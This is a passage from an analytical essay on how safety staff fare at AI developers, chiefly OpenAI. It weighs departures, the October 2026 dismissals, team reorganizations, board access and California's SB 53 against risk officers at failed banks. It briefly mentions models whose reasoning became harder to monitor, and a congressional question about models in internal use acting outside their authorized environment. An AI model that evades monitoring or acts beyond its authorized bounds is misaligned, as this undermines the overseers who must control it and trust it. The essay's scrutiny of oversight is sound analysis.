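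The timing of the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 is harder to defend, because Astra was already at or near the threshold. But OpenAI also knows far more about Critical models than it did in 2025, and it may well produce a better rule. A change to the instruction to halt development would matter most. If OpenAI weakens that instruction, the most useful document it could publish would be the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

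## Safety staff, posts and access to the board at AI developers

OpenAI keeps most of its Safety Advisory Group's advice private, so outsiders must judge the influence of safety staff mostly by who leaves, what they say, who replaces them and whom the replacements report to. Similar changes preceded the losses at several of the six banks, but they can also have innocent explanations. Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI, which may have had more trouble than its competitors or may have staff who are more willing to talk.

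### Leaving over a disagreement

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team worked on controlling AI more capable than people and never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’* quotes Leike as writing that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

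Ilya Sutskever, who ran the team with Leike, had announced his own departure a couple of days earlier. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI "that is both safe and beneficial," Fortune (2024) reported, which gave a very different impression of the company than Leike did. Polite departure statements are hard to interpret, though, because until that month OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the press found out.

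Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for human-level AI, resigned in October 2024 and wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for it. He also cited limits on what he could publish as a reason for leaving, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* in the newsletter Obsolete.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Neither company responded immediately, although Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

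These statements appear sincere, but they are hard to check. Leike and Coxon described priorities, whereas Roseman could point to a particular limit, a meeting and a scenario that the directors had rejected. A resignation is stronger evidence if the person was responsible for the safety work and names a decision that others can look up, and stronger still if colleagues independently describe the same decision.

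High turnover across a company is the most likely reason to mistake safety staff's departures for a sign of sidelining. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy within about a month. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quoted one source who considered this an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. OpenAI's data center chief also left, after the company had divided most of his job among three executives, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. Over the same summer, the company lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics, its chief futurist and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Axios does not attribute any of those four exits to a dispute. Because so many people were leaving other departments, the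 safety exits may just be part of the general turnover.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. A week later the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which contained a letter to the board's safety committee and two advisory bodies. They also posted short explanations on social media.

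| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason for the dismissal, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the break-in | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-led work on structured safety arguments | She had opened an executive's e-mail | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes |
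| Mikita Balesni | Tested models for misalignment and worked with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable | He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the three fired safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) but did not disclose the specific violations.

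Korbak's case resembles that of Paul Moore, whose job at HBOS was to criticize the people who later complained about him. Korbak's job was to tell outsiders about an embarrassing incident, and by his account OpenAI dismissed him for how he did it. HBOS did at least commission an inquiry, which had faults but whose findings eventually became public.

Some evidence supports each side. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. If that is true, it is harder to call those policies clear. But METR had published its report in late August, so firing Korbak a month later could not have suppressed it. Wang's case concerned an executive's e-mail and had no obvious connection with METR, which fits OpenAI's description of several violations better than it fits a single act of retaliation. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing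 the rules on outside contacts that applied in August, giving the date it opened its investigation, and disclosing whether it kept other employees who had shared similar material.

Korbak said he learned in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety that he had lost the company's trust. He did not say who decided to dismiss him. At Washington Mutual and MF Global, the chief executive removed the risk officer. If OpenAI's head of safety supported the dismissals, it is less clear that impatient executives were behind them, but the remaining staff may feel that no one senior is on their side.

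Colleagues react more to what they believe was the reason for a dismissal than to the actual reason. Two Lehman executives moved cautiously because they thought Gelband had lost his job for opposing certain loans. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers are now afraid to speak, but as dismissed employees they are not neutral witnesses. Better evidence will be whether OpenAI keeps Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and whether its staff continue to talk freely to them.

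### Posts that change hands

OpenAI had two senior safety posts, head of Preparedness and head of safety systems. The head of Preparedness oversaw the assessment of catastrophic dangers. Aleksander Madry held that job first, followed by Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who stepped down abruptly in April 2025. Johannes Heidecke succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024 and told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving.

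According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI immediately named Saachi Jain interim head of safety while it looked for a permanent one. She had already led safety teams there. About five weeks later, a spokesperson called her "our head of safety." Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, left its top risk post to a committee for months. A two-year tenure like Heidecke's is also not alarming in itself at a company that was growing so fast.

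When a safety post changes hands, outsiders usually learn the names and rough dates from the press. They should also look at how long the post was empty, what the new holder had done before, and whether the job kept its rank and powers. A post that passes quickly from one expert to another may be healthier than one held for years by a poorly qualified executive.

The corresponding post at Anthropic shows no sign of rapid turnover. Jared Kaplan had held it for 16 months when he defended the company's new policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI spread the responsibility among several people in their 2025 rules, so they have no single post that could be visibly vacant.

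### Teams dissolved or moved

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized its safety teams.

| Team | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | OpenAI disbanded it as both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Brundage resigned, and other departments absorbed his team |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | OpenAI disbanded it and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist; he resigned in July |
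| Preparedness | July 2026 | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it; OpenAI denies this |

Gizmodo described Mission Alignment as the apparent successor to Superalignment. If so, OpenAI disbanded Superalignment and then its replacement within two years.

The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team is partly about wording. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had assigned biological risk, hacking and other subjects to senior people in existing teams. OpenAI said it had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders for these subjects all reported to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) includes both accounts. It first argued that no single team now had the whole picture, and later added OpenAI's response.

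Someone needs to see all the results together. A model slightly below the thresholds for both hacking and AI research could be more dangerous than it appears from either result alone, because it could use one ability to extend the other. For the same reason, a bank wants one officer to add up what three divisions have lent to office landlords. If Jain receives every result and has time to study them, OpenAI may have lost little by spreading the work out.

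The reported reorganization looked bad because it came a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. About a week later, on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical hacking ability in Astra. The assessors could still produce a result that delayed an important product. This is the best evidence that concern about the reorganization was unwarranted, although the staff may have done much of the testing under the old arrangement.

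Also in July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told employees that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose job he expanded to vice president of research and safety. In a memo seen by WIRED, he explained that the demands on safety were increasing because the company was training models faster and releasing them more often. Stan counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

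Glaese knows the subject, having been OpenAI's head of alignment, and she is not a product executive. But researchers build the models that safety staff are supposed to check, and under American bank guidelines an executive in the first line may not oversee a risk unit. Chen could answer that safety staff who work alongside researchers will hear about a dangerous model sooner. Similarly, the supervisors who compared 11 financial firms in 2007 found that risk staff at the more successful firms dealt more often with the business.

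OpenAI's new guidelines on training would let the head of safety veto a training run, so Jain could have to stop work that researchers under her own superior want to continue. If she does so and keeps her job, the reporting line will matter much less. Without such a test, outsiders trying to judge her independence would have to know who sets the safety staff's pay, whether the staff now learn of training runs earlier, and whether Jain can take a disagreement to someone above Glaese.

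### Reaching the directors

When OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Sam Altman was one of the directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). The committee was supposed to make recommendations on critical safety decisions, many of which Altman made himself as chief executive. He left the committee that September, when it also gained powers beyond advising, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024).

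OpenAI's safety committee receives regular reports on tests of current and future models and on their behavior after release, according to Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI’s Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned*. Lehman's directors also got regular reports, but executives decided how much detail to include. Knowing how often the committee meets safety staff without executives present would be more useful, and OpenAI could publish that number without revealing anything confidential.

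Korbak and colleagues give some evidence of direct contact, saying that Balesni discussed his work on industry-wide commitments with board members and top executives. They also mention a rumor that one of them had improperly shared a memo meant for the board. They deny the rumor and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, wrote to OpenAI's directors. By his account, his memo followed a major security incident and warned that foreign spies could steal the company's models, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for sending it. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, relays his story, including his belief that the memo contributed to his dismissal in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* instead attributes the firing of Aschenbrenner and a colleague to alleged leaks. OpenAI later told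 The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

If the warning happened as he describes, it is more worrying than the lack of a formal channel, because he could reach the directors, as Cathcart could at Washington Mutual, but the company penalized him for it. The lack of a written channel would be a false alarm if a company has none because its directors already talk to the safety staff. To find out, someone would have to ask the directors and the safety staff separately, since a company's own account may be unreliable. Silicon Valley Bank's parent told shareholders about private sessions ten months after supervisors had found that they were not taking place.

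On paper, Anthropic's policy of October 2024 gave staff an anonymous way to report violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer and a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind is further from the top board, because the company belongs to Alphabet, whose directors also oversee a search engine and an advertising business.

### Losing experienced staff

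In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the safety of very advanced AI remained. He said the departures were not coordinated and described them as people "sort of individually giving up."

Ordinary turnover would probably not explain such a loss. If a company loses 20 percent of its staff a year, a group of 30 should lose about four people in eight months, or eight people at 40 percent a year. Kokotajlo's figures imply that 14 left, but he was a critic of the company, and the total depends heavily on who counts as safety staff.

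The safety committee of OpenAI's board also lost experience. Five OpenAI experts originally sat on it alongside the directors, but by April 2025 only two were still in the same or similar jobs, according to Obsolete. Credit Suisse lost a smaller share, about two-fifths, of a much larger group of senior risk managers before Archegos defaulted.

Unlike Credit Suisse, which filled most of those vacancies with its own junior staff, OpenAI also hired experienced people from outside. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI. A list of departures doesn't count these hires. To tell whether the departures amount to a real loss, an outsider would need the number of experienced safety staff at the start and end of each year, and the corresponding figures for the rest of the company.

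Some who leave continue the same work elsewhere. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who wanted to focus on AI safety, both joined Anthropic in 2024. Their departures weakened OpenAI, but the industry kept their expertise. A bank's depositors gain little if the risk officer who understood the problem now works for a competitor.

### Where the comparison with banks is weak

Many safety researchers build parts of the models they assess, whereas a bank's credit officer does not make loans. Korbak, for instance, investigated why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. People with this knowledge depend less on the business for facts than Credit Suisse's credit risk team did. That makes a merger with research less worrying but departures more so, because the company loses a way of finding the danger as well as a critic. Researchers may also be reluctant to condemn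 a model they helped to make.

Many employees own shares in their company, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public. A researcher who must stay another two years to keep $3 million in shares has a strong reason to keep quiet. Safety staff's silence is therefore weaker evidence of what they think than it would be if they earned only a salary. For the same reason, someone who gives up shares to resign in protest deserves to be taken more seriously. Bank risk officers often own shares too, so AI developers differ from banks here only in degree.

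Measures of the danger from AI models are much less settled than measures of credit exposure. Everyone at Credit Suisse could see that Archegos was over its limit, even if they disagreed about what to do, whereas two competent researchers can honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A protest resignation at an AI developer is therefore weaker evidence that the company was wrong than one at a bank. But without an agreed measure, the developer depends more on experienced people's judgment and can more easily dismiss their concerns as a difference of opinion.

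The lack of outside supervision makes these signs more worrying. A bank examiner can read minutes, demand records and interview a risk officer in private. When Greg Casar, a member of Congress, asked Anthropic about hacking incidents involving its models, he had to rely on a letter. Anthropic replied two weeks later, but the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions, including how often models in internal use had acted outside their authorized environment. METR has had more access, but only because OpenAI agreed to it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that only AI companies currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

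Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew whether its risk committee was meeting the chief risk officer alone, although their confidential supervision did not prevent the bank's failure. Nobody outside OpenAI can find out whether its safety committee holds comparable meetings with safety staff.

The signs are also less worrying because AI researchers argue in public. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, while Moore waited more than four years to tell his story. A count of public disputes will make AI developers look worse than banks whose equally bitter arguments took place in private.

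### What an open letter and a new law add

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories gave few details about those concerns.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatures came from OpenAI. Outsiders learned from the letter that many more people were worried about the speed of development than the few who had already resigned.

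They did not learn about any particular model or decision. The letter also called for government action and did not accuse any employer, so signing it was less risky than opposing a release. Anthropic's chief executive made a similar appeal that autumn. The signatures therefore do not show that management was overruling its safety staff.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more useful to an employee with a specific complaint. It protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone with authority inside the company. The employer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

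The law also helps establish why someone was dismissed, which was hard to do for Moore and Roseman. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway, so it loses if the evidence on that point is evenly balanced.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives staff a route to the board that does not depend on the chief executive's goodwill, though the directors can still choose not to act. Outside scorecards have also graded AI developers' whistleblowing policies, but they cannot force a company to have one.

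SB 53 would probably not have helped Korbak much, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. The law also does not protect someone who goes to the press. A person like Coxon, who objects to the race between companies, might have no specific danger or violation to report.

Most of the information the law produces will also stay confidential. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymous, combined summary of the reports each year. It may show that safety staff are reporting dangers more often, but it will not show which companies they work for.
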